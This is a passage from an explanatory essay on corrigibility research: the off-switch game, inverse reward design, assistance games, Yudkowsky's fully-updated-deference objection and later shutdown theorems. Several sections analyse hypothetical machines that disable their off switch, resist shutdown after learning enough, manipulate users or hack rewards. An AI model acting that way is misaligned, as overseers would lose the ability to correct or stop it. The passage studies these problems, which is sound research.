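If people's signals can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences. Neth thinks these beliefs are probably just as hard to get right as an objective, and part of the appeal of Russell's approach is that designers don't have to write down the right one. One of Russell's examples is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking anyone.

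Neth objects to the guarantee that machines will defer, though he accepts that they might still do so most of the time. A proof may not apply to the machines people build if its assumptions are strong, and it may not establish much if they are weak.

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one decision | R overrules H more often as it learns what she wants | Milli and colleagues |
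| R knows which features matter to H | R treats sensible orders as mistakes | Milli and colleagues |
| R has nothing to gain after shutdown | R stays on to propose something else | Freedman and Gleave |
| R's belief follows a bell curve | R needs a different test for when to defer | Wängberg and colleagues |
| R's reward formula is correct | R ignores shutdown commands | Carey |
| H knows everything R knows | R sometimes acts without asking a rational H | Garber and colleagues |
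| R maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule | R may refuse free information | Neth |
| H's signals never mislead R | A confident R acts without asking | Neth |

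## What else did the Berkeley group build on uncertain objectives?

From 2017 on, Russell's colleagues and students at Berkeley applied the idea behind the off-switch game to other problems, starting with badly written reward functions. For years they could solve these problems only in toy settings, such as a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. In 2025 they trained an assistant that helped real people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The usual way of training language models is still quite different from this approach.

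### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, whereas the standard model treats it as the definition of the robot's goal. They called the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one **inverse reward design**.

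In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She has only dirt paths and lawns in mind, and her reward function works well on both. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in.

The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the environment they had in mind. If w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote and w is a possible list of true weights, the robot's belief after reading w̃ is

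P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior belief. φ̃ describes what a robot following w̃ would do in Alice's environment, such as how many squares of each terrain it would cross, so w·φ̃ is how good that behavior is if w is true. β measures how well Alice designs rewards, so a larger β means fewer mistakes, whereas in the off-switch game it means more. Z(w) is the total of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the reward functions she could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favor any w that gives a high score to everything.

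Alice's environment contains no lava, so the number of lava squares in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function she writes. The formula therefore always multiplies the weight on lava by zero, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. The robot learns what Alice thinks of grass, and also that her reward function gives it no information about lava.

### Why the robot also has to be cautious

The robot may still cross the lava even if it knows it is uncertain. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +8, −1 or −10. It can take a shortcut across four squares of dirt and two of lava, or a detour across ten squares of dirt.

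| Value of a lava square | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +8 | 12 | −10 |
| −1 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. The averaging argument applies again because the robot can't ask Alice about lava on the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is −24 and the detour's is −10, so the robot takes the detour.

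Worst-case planning creates a new problem, because the robot's choice depends on where the zero point is set. If the robot measures every path relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 in all three cases. The detour scores −22, −4 and +14, so its worst case is −22 and the robot takes the shortcut into the lava. Changing the zero point this way doesn't affect the choice of a robot that maximizes expected reward.

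The designers therefore have to give the robot a sensible reference point. One option is its starting position, which makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Another is its typical behavior in Alice's environment, which makes it fall back on what it would have done there. The second option worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests. In the example, that behavior is walking over familiar dirt, so the robot goes around the lava.

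For the main experiment, the researchers generated training maps of dirt and grass and test maps that were 5 percent lava, then counted how often the robot entered the lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements per square, and Alice had forgotten that lava might exist. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since they could mistake lava for a target.

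The method also handled a simple form of reward hacking, in which a robot earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings of lava, which one of them registered as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered.

These were all simulations, with a simple model of how designers make mistakes. The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Another extension, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This made reward design easier and led to better behavior.

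### Cooking with a robot that expects to be taught

In the original theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the best strategies assumed a perfectly rational human who had coordinated with the robot in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) instead modeled the human as noisily rational, drawing on research into how people teach. She considers how each action will change the robot's beliefs, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting her actions.

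In one of their examples, the human, H, wants soup, but the robot, R, thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and on her second turn H waits when she could have added it. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses the hint and never works out what she wants. A robot that expects to be taught infers from the same wait that she doesn't want salad, since she would have added the spinach if she did, so it helps her make soup.

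With four possible recipes, the simulated pairs made the right one this often:

| How reliably H chooses | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Teaching-aware CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when H's actions are nearly random, because R can't tell a hint from a mistake.

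Malik and colleagues then made such games much faster to solve. The planner works backward from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how R would respond to anything H might do. Because H knows her own goal, the planner can calculate her best action for each recipe directly instead of trying every rule that the imaginary coordinator could give her. It then has to choose only among R's actions. The researchers proved that this shortcut still finds the best strategy. It also works with a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how good each action is.

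With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved even the six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds.

Larger games produced stranger teaching. In one solution to the sandwich-or-soup game, H does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. This wastes her turn, but R can tell she wants a sandwich because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Real people might not do this. When the simulated H didn't teach, the pair made the right recipe only about 70 percent of the time if she was otherwise rational, and about 40 percent if she wasn't. The researchers found some encouraging signs of teaching in a pilot study with people, which they called very preliminary.

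### Helping someone who doesn't know what she likes

In all these models, H already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what she likes, like the shopper who had never eaten a banana. In each round, she requests one of several options, and the robot gives her either that option or a different one. She experiences the result, but the robot sees only her next request.

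Suppose Harriet knows that black tea is worth 6 to her. Green tea is usually worth 10, but her first cup is badly brewed and worth 0, so she asks for black tea from then on. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will conclude that she prefers black tea and always serve it, while one that models her as still learning will occasionally bring her green tea anyway. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can help in this way, with the pair eventually settling on the best option, as long as she most often requests whatever has been best on average so far.

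They also found that someone who learns well alone isn't necessarily the easiest person to help. If Harriet follows a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, she asks for the same tea after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup. On her own, she would abandon even her favorite after each bad cup. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last cup was good, so it can choose as well as if it had tasted the tea itself.

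The researchers tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, where each result was worth 1 or 0. Win-stay-lose-shift with a robot's help scored 3.5 points less than always choosing the best option, while the best strategy without help scored 3.2 less. For all but one of the simulated learners, a robot that wrongly assumed they already knew their preferences was worse than no robot. One learner, who usually chose whatever had been best so far, gained 2.13 points from a robot with the right model of her and lost 3.95 with the wrong one.

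Chan and colleagues used simple learning rules in place of real people, but their result still complicates the case for deference. The robot sometimes helps Harriet by giving her something she didn't request, and to do this well, it needs an accurate model of how she learns.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem with people. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, because nobody can foresee them all and some things are too difficult to describe or check. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. They call badly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so they think researchers should plan for them, as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

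One lesson from economics is that a stronger reward can produce worse results. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may be better. Similarly, engineers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers. They might get better driving overall by weakening the reward for speed.

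The comparison also suggests that a machine could look to law and social norms for what its reward function leaves out. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Law and social norms fill the gap, and she knows she may have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background and will knock the vase over.

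Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that engineers can solve this by programming in a fixed list of norms. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but not if the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods. They want machines that can work out what a community would expect in a new situation. This goes beyond the off-switch game, where the robot learns only from one person's choice, but they offer it only as a research agenda.

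They also apply economic theory to oversight. In one model of organizations, employees put less effort into gathering information if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them. Designers might face a similar tradeoff, because a person needs information to use an off switch sensibly, but a strategic machine may have reasons to withhold it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) later extended the contract comparison to language models.

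### From recipes to Minecraft

"Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning," a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares a robot that learns a person's reward function before acting on it with an assistant, which can act while it is still learning. The difference matters when the robot can do something useful before it knows everything. If Harriet is out and might want either curry or pasta for dinner, a robot that learns first has to wait for her. An assistant can chop the onions, which both dishes need, and ask her about the rest when she gets home.

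Shah and colleagues also showed that if the human's behavior follows a fixed rule, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. This was a familiar type of problem, but researchers still couldn't solve large examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, addressed a much larger example.

In the Berkeley group's version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can place or break blocks, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. The goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

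PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions.

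To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated human. They recorded five people building houses and compared several ways of imitating them. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted their actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with planning. This raises a concern about the theory, because the off-switch game and most of its successors describe people as rational or noisily rational.

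The simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks on average when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, where the assistant built about 26 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by **supervised fine-tuning**, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good behavior, here from an expert human assistant. This assistant built about 3 percent of the house and saved the human only about four actions.

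Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three assistants, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove others itself.

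This is the closest the group has come to showing in practice that a machine can treat correction as information. But the game has no off switch, so the study doesn't test whether the assistant would let people stop it. The task is also unusually tidy, because each block in a finished house is either right or wrong, and the researchers had a large collection of houses for training.

Some of the same researchers have tried to build assistants that don't guess people's goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's control over her surroundings. Such an assistant might clear a path for someone without knowing where she is going. This approach doesn't need a list of possible goals, but it loses the off-switch game's explanation for deference, which requires the machine to learn what she wants.

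### Successors in 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell coauthored, gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over T rounds, the human and assistant together achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T to the power of ¾. The average shortfall per round shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The researchers also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

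Engineers are also trying to remove the fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm whose user might want to open an oven, pour coffee or do almost anything else. The system proposes likely goals for the scene, infers which one the user has in mind and helps her move the arm toward it. The designers let her override this help with her own inputs, whereas in the off-switch game the robot decides whether to let a person switch it off.

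### How this differs from training language models

The Berkeley group did much of this work before large language models became the center of AI research. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that people at the time discussed a naive plan to use inverse reinforcement learning to extract human values from a huge record of behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize those values. CIRL was an attempt to address some of the many problems people saw in this plan.

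Language model developers take a different approach. They first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent mix of automatic checks, written criteria applied by a judge, and reward models calibrated to human judgments. The developers also kept training runs short and had people evaluate the model regularly.

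In this kind of training, it is mostly the developers who question whether the objective is right. They can change the scoring between runs, but during a run the model learns to get high scores. In an assistance game, the machine itself has an incentive to find out what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that standard training gives a model little incentive to ask clarifying questions and may reward it for deceiving the people who rate its answers.

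They suggest turning conversations into assistance games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, another would learn to help, and a third would be given the task and judge the result. A coding assistant could be trained to pass tests that the user can't see, which would reward it for finding bugs she hasn't noticed. This remains a proposal, and it relies on the judge being hard to fool. Training on such a game also wouldn't guarantee that the model tracks its uncertainty as the theory describes, since developers would select only for good results.

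In his 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool for studying what can go wrong when people try to tell machines what they want. He said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games might make them easier to control, but would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction. In his view, a system powerful enough to pose that threat would need to track its uncertainty about people's goals far better than existing methods allowed, so researchers should invest heavily in ways of estimating that uncertainty.

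## Will a machine stop deferring once it has learned enough?

A machine will probably stop deferring to people if it can learn what they want without deferring to them and expects them to make mistakes. Yudkowsky made this objection to Russell's approach in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. If people know something about the machine's goal that it doesn't, its best plan may be to learn that from them and then act without them. The Berkeley researchers accept part of this argument and mainly disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely the machine is to learn the wrong thing.

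### Watching Harriet before booking

In Russell's hotel example, Robbie thinks the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to Harriet, and asking her is worth 18 if she always decides correctly. Suppose she instead makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, at random. When she is wrong, she turns down every good room, which is worth 0, and accepts every bad one, for an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Asking her is then worth

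0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (−8) = 15.4.

This is still better than booking without asking, which is worth 10, so in the off-switch game Robbie asks.

Now suppose he can instead disable his switch, watch Harriet for free until he knows what the room is worth to her, and book it only if she would be glad to have it. This plan is worth 18, 2.6 more than asking.

Robbie disables the switch because Harriet makes mistakes. If she never made any, both plans would be worth 18. He could also watch her first and then ask anyway, but she would wrongly refuse a tenth of the good rooms he proposed, and he would get 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

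Robbie also has to read Harriet's preferences accurately. If watching her leads him to the wrong decision with probability q, the plan is worth 18 − 26q, which is more than 15.4 only if q is below 10 percent. He therefore has to be wrong about her preferences less often than she is. Neth doubts that a machine can be certain of learning people's actual preferences, and a machine that shared this doubt would have less reason to rely on watching. Robbie also has to consider whether watching her and disabling the switch would together reduce the plan's value by more than 2.6.

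The off-switch game rules this plan out, because Robbie can learn about the room only from Harriet's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already called this an important limitation of their model.

### The sixth option

Yudkowsky's own example is about a much more powerful machine. It believes that one of three utility functions is its true goal and considers each equally likely. No single outcome does well on all three. The machine also believes that people, left to themselves, would pursue something close to the true goal. When it starts working on the first goal and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, it concludes that the first goal is wrong and gives each of the others a probability of 50 percent.

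Yudkowsky gives no figures, but suppose that fully achieving the true goal is worth 100. The machine can pick one of the two remaining goals or divide its efforts between them, and either way it expects 50. If people would achieve 60 on their own after turning it off, it should allow the shutdown. This can be true even if people are much less capable than the machine, because they know which goal to pursue. With a hundred equally likely goals, the machine would expect only 1 from guessing, so shutdown would be better if people would achieve more than 1 on their own.

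So far the machine has had five options: pursue one of the three goals, compromise, or shut down. Yudkowsky adds a sixth, which is to avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it knows which goal is right, then pursue it. If gathering the evidence sacrifices little value, this option is worth nearly 100, so the machine resists shutdown.

The machine may resist before it has learned anything. It can't yet tell whether the second or third goal is right, but it can predict that in either case it will achieve more if it is still running. Designers therefore can't count on a safe early period in which the machine defers out of ignorance.

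### Could designers keep it uncertain?

One possible solution is to give the machine uncertainty that it can't resolve. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The machine defers because it believes people's behavior depends on the true goal, and if it does, the machine can learn the goal by watching them.

Designers might instead make the machine believe that people would behave the same way whichever goal was right. But the machine would then defer only if that behavior did fairly well on every remaining goal, and a more capable machine could probably find something that did better on all of them. If the machine's uncertainty has nothing to do with people, the averaging argument applies, and it acts as if it had one fixed goal.

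Yudkowsky thought the machine would need to doubt its own ability to learn the right answer. Programmers who reach for the button may believe that the machine will come to the wrong conclusion however much evidence it gathers, and to defer for the same reason, the machine would have to believe this too. An ordinary Bayesian agent can't easily do so, because if it learns that it has made an error, it corrects the error and trusts the result.

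Yudkowsky compared this with a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man in Damascus that he will die in whichever city he chooses, whether he stays or flees to Aleppo. Any decision he makes gives him a reason to change it. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, and Yudkowsky suggested them as a direction for research but did not have a design.

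### Does it matter if deference ends?

In the hotel example, Harriet loses control of her bookings when Robbie stops deferring, but she is better off. She gets an average of 18 instead of 15.4 because he knows what she wants and no longer acts on her mistakes.

Both sides accept this. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if designers had set up the learning correctly and the machine had truly resolved its uncertainty, "you do actually not need an off switch". Yudkowsky writes that if people knew how to specify a starting point from which a machine would reliably learn their true values, they could tell it to improve itself as fast as it wanted. They wouldn't need to program it to be careful while it learned; they could tell it that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait another month before trying anything large.

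People need the switch when the machine has learned the wrong thing. Suppose Harriet looks longest at photographs of rooms that appall her, but Robbie assumes that the longer she looks, the more she likes the room. After enough watching, he is certain of the wrong conclusion about every room. He books the bad rooms and none of the good ones, so Harriet gets −8 on average. But he still expects 18, as he would if he had read her correctly, so he is just as willing to disable the switch.

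Yudkowsky puts this more generally. Let V be what people really value and T the goal the machine will have after learning from all the evidence it can get. If T is close to V, people don't need to correct the machine. If T is far from V, a sufficiently intelligent machine will resist correction as it would if its designers had given it T as a fixed goal. It will also resist attempts to change its learning rule. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of a machine that drugs people to satisfy them.

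A defender of Russell's approach can reply that this objection blames uncertainty for a different problem. Suppose the machine's initial beliefs give some probability to people's true preferences, and it learns well. If it still thinks shutdown would be bad for people after considering everything those people know, it is probably right, and more capable machines should be wrong less often.

This works for mistakes about facts, but the learning rule partly determines what the machine counts as a mistake. More intelligence would help Robbie measure how long Harriet looks at each photograph, but it would not help him discover that he had misunderstood what her looking meant. So the designers still need a rule that gives the right answer after unlimited evidence. Many people wanted an off switch so that they could stop the machine if that rule was wrong.

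A more modest case for uncertainty is that no machine will reach this limit for a long time. Researchers might improve their models of human behavior as fast as machines become more capable, so that each generation of machines understands people well enough to be useful and safe. This is a hope about the pace of research, though, and the off-switch theorem doesn't support it.

### Could there always be more to learn?

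In 2021, Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a machine would eventually learn everything it could from human behavior and would then be in the same position as the agent in MIRI's corrigibility paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that this might never happen if people's preferences change.

In the hotel example, Robbie should ask Harriet again if there is more than a 10 percent chance that a good room has become a bad one for her since he last checked, or the reverse. But he could also watch her again. Changing preferences give him a reason to keep paying attention to her, which is weaker than a reason to let her stop him.

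Russell gives a related reason why machines will remain uncertain in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *Human Compatible*. He says that nobody can build in the right objective, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. His example is again the durian he has never tasted. People's uncertainty about their own preferences makes full updating less likely, but it doesn't always give a machine a reason to defer. If Harriet doesn't know whether she would like durian, Robbie can't find out from her decision about ordering it.

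A person is more useful to a machine when she learns something before it does. In the same interview, Russell describes a passenger in a self-driving car who is on her way to the airport when a hospital calls to say her child has been run over. The car might know her preferences perfectly and still need her to tell it to turn around. This kind of deference could last as long as people learn things their machines don't, but a sufficiently capable car might listen to the call and not need to be told.

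In his interview, Hadfield-Menell also questioned the assumption that Robbie can learn what Harriet wants without any effort from her. People often have to work out what they want, which takes time and can be psychologically demanding. He therefore thought that in the best solution to an assistance game, the machine would not fully identify the person's utility function, even if it could. If Harriet has no opinion about a hotel until she thinks about it, Robbie can't learn her opinion just by watching her. He may have to ask, and he should do so only when the decision is worth her effort.

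His broadest reply was that it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit. He expected future AI to depend as much on managing goals as on achieving them, and pointed out that many successful systems already look little like ideal Bayesian agents. This reply avoids Yudkowsky's conclusion by dropping his assumption that the machine is fully rational. But the off-switch theorem makes the same assumption, so it can't explain why a machine that isn't fully rational would defer.

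### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Scott Alexander, who belonged to neither group, tried to explain the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He said it had taken him a long time to understand Yudkowsky's objection.

In his version, people build a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color, which it guesses is blue. People try to turn it off, pointing out that they know their favorite color and would probably use a lot of it if the machine left the universe to them. The machine asks what the color is, and they say it is red. It then kills everybody and makes red paperclips.

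Russell told Alexander that the argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". The machine in the story could behave this way only if it had started out certain that people wanted the universe filled with paperclips. Russell's machine would start with a weak prior over many possible preferences and gradually narrow it, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe people.

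Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop looking for evidence, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further searching to lose more than it would gain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thought that with any learning rule people know how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

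Russell also questioned the sixth option. If the machine plans only to keep observing, and this is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. If the plan might do harm, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people would agree to it. By the reasoning in the off-switch paper, the machine should then give them the chance to switch it off.

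This reply is right if people never make mistakes. Suppose Robbie asks Harriet for permission to watch her and then book whatever she would like. If she is perfectly rational, she agrees, so he loses nothing by asking. If she wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time, asking reduces the value of the plan from 18 to 16.2, and he does better by going ahead without asking. The same thing happens if Harriet makes no mistakes but Robbie has misunderstood her values, because some of her correct decisions will look like mistakes to him.

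Russell and Alexander also disagreed about small errors in the utility function. Alexander had written that the machine would resist even if its utility function were only 0.1 percent different from the true one. Russell replied that if maximizing a slightly wrong function still gave people at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the machine. That is true, but Russell applied the percentage to outcomes, while Alexander had applied it to the functions themselves. As Russell had argued in 2014, a small difference in the objective can lead to a much worse outcome.

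Alexander had also suggested that learning preferences only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but people can write an algorithm to find it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them, so looking for one is progress toward a machine that people would never need to stop. But he said it was not progress toward a machine they could stop, because one with an error in its rule wouldn't let them fix it.

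Alexander didn't feel qualified to decide between Russell and Yudkowsky. He thought their main disagreement was over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. He thought everything Russell wrote made sense unless this could happen, in which case everything Yudkowsky wrote did.

### Can behavior show what people want?

Hadfield-Menell gave Filan a reason to think a machine could have such a model. Suppose a machine finds a pattern of activity in Harriet's brain that reliably predicts what she will do next. The pattern might mean that she is looking forward to ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop. The machine can predict her equally well under both interpretations, so further observation alone won't show which is right. To tell them apart, the machine needs an assumption about which parts of her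 behavior reflect what she wants.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell accepted that people are far from rational but said it is still possible to learn their preferences. It is logically possible, he said, that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves. But if a player resigned every time he could win in one obvious move, it would make no sense to say he wanted to win. Russell therefore suggested starting with easy decisions, such as a choice between a lump of coal and a $1,000 bill, and working back to harder ones.

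Easy decisions could also correct Robbie's mistake about the photographs. If Harriet flatly refuses a room after staring at it for ten minutes, he should doubt his theory, provided his designers allowed him to consider that it might be wrong. Easy decisions would help less with the tic, because Harriet never decides to have it.

*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book by someone who had spent two summers working at CHAI, argued that Russell had answered only part of the objection. Russell wants the machine's hypotheses to include the truth, and he wants the machine to be able to add features it had not considered. The reviewer still didn't see what would stop a machine with a good model from working out everything Harriet would do and then refusing further correction. That might be fine if her true preferences could be extracted from her behavior, but the reviewer worried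 about how many things the designers would have to get right first.

One difficulty is identifying Harriet. Designers have to tell the machine whose preferences to learn before it has developed a model of the world, and that model may contain nothing that neatly matches what they mean by "this person". The machine may also reorganize the model later to make better predictions. It could then learn the preferences of something that is not quite Harriet, and would give her objections less weight.

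## What did later corrigibility research keep from the game, and what did it replace?

Later researchers kept the off-switch game's simple setup, in which a machine can act, stop or wait for a person whose decision carries information. They also kept its method of calculating exactly what the machine gains or loses by waiting. But most of them replaced its explanation for deference, which was the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Many later designs are meant to make a machine accept shutdown even if it has the wrong goal and no doubts about it.

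### A stricter standard for shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, defined a property called **shutdown instructability**. In their model, the machine makes a decision, the human may ask it to shut down, and the machine decides how to respond. The human can behave in any way at all, whereas in the off-switch game she is at least roughly rational. A machine has the property if it meets three conditions:

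- **Obedience:** Whenever the human asks it to shut down, it does, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** The machine makes sure that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, going ahead would be worse for her. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution:** Shutting the machine down would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral baseline of 0.

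The caution condition stops a machine from making itself indispensable. Suppose Robbie wants to book Harriet a hotel room and cancels her only other reservation before she decides whether to let him. If she shuts him down, she will have nowhere to sleep, so she may sensibly let him book the room even if she dislikes it. Robbie has taken away her safe alternative without disobeying or deceiving her.

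Carey and Everitt proved that a machine with this property benefits the human on average. Whatever she has observed, she stops the machine if going ahead would be worse for her than shutdown. She therefore does at least as well as she would by always shutting it down, which caution guarantees is worth at least 0.

The obedience condition requires a machine to obey even mistaken requests to shut down. A machine that defers only because it is uncertain can fail this condition, because it may overrule a person it thinks is wrong. It might still shut down whenever she needs it to, a property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. They proved that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) has this property if the machine knows the person's values and everything she has observed, can control its own shutdown, and never receives an unnecessary request. Outside such restricted cases,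 they write, CIRL "can often fail to be shutdown instructable".

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants. The chatbot works out her real preference and does the reverse of what she asked, so she gets the outcome she wants. But if she simply wanted to be obeyed, the same behavior would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt proved that only a machine that is obedient and keeps the human vigilant is safe against every such change in what she wants, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

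Uncertainty still has a role in their theory. Suppose a cautious machine always shuts down when it should, stays on in some cases, and can control its own shutdown. If it can also never rule out that a request is correct, it must obey the requests it receives.

They also proposed an algorithm that maximizes any reward subject to the three conditions. It meets those conditions by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the human. They acknowledge that engineers who could supply that knowledge would have much less need for a shutdown command. The standard also requires constant supervision and allows some manipulation. For example, a machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person might still prefer to leave it on.

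### Does the request tell the machine anything?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied shutdown without assuming that the machine cares about people's preferences. He proved three theorems about machines that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button.

Soares and colleagues had already shown that a machine has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it would rather stay on, and to cause the button to be pressed if it would rather shut down. Thornley's first theorem gives this result under weaker assumptions than expected-utility maximization. Among other things, the machine must have consistent preferences, think at least one step ahead, and not care about tampering with the button apart from its consequences.

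A machine could avoid both temptations if it were indifferent about shutdown, but the second theorem shows that an ordinary machine rarely would be. For example, suppose a research machine can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine is indifferent between the two runs in a pair, adding a fact to either run makes it prefer that run. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. The third theorem shows that a patient machine will sometimes give up part of its goal now to control the button later, and will give up more the more patient it is.

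In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the lesson of the off-switch game to answer Thornley's first theorem. In Thornley's setup, nobody has yet asked the machine to do anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person can ask the machine to shut down, and the machine updates its beliefs before deciding what to do about the button.

For example, suppose a machine assigns a 0.5 percent chance to its work causing a catastrophe worth −1,000, and otherwise the work is worth 10. Carrying on has an expected value of about 5. The machine also estimates that people would ask it to stop in 90 percent of the catastrophic cases and 5 percent of the others. If they ask, its probability of a catastrophe rises to about 8 percent, and the expected value of carrying on falls to about −74. Thornley's theorem still holds, but the request has changed the machine's preference, so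 the machine should shut down and has no reason to tamper with the button.

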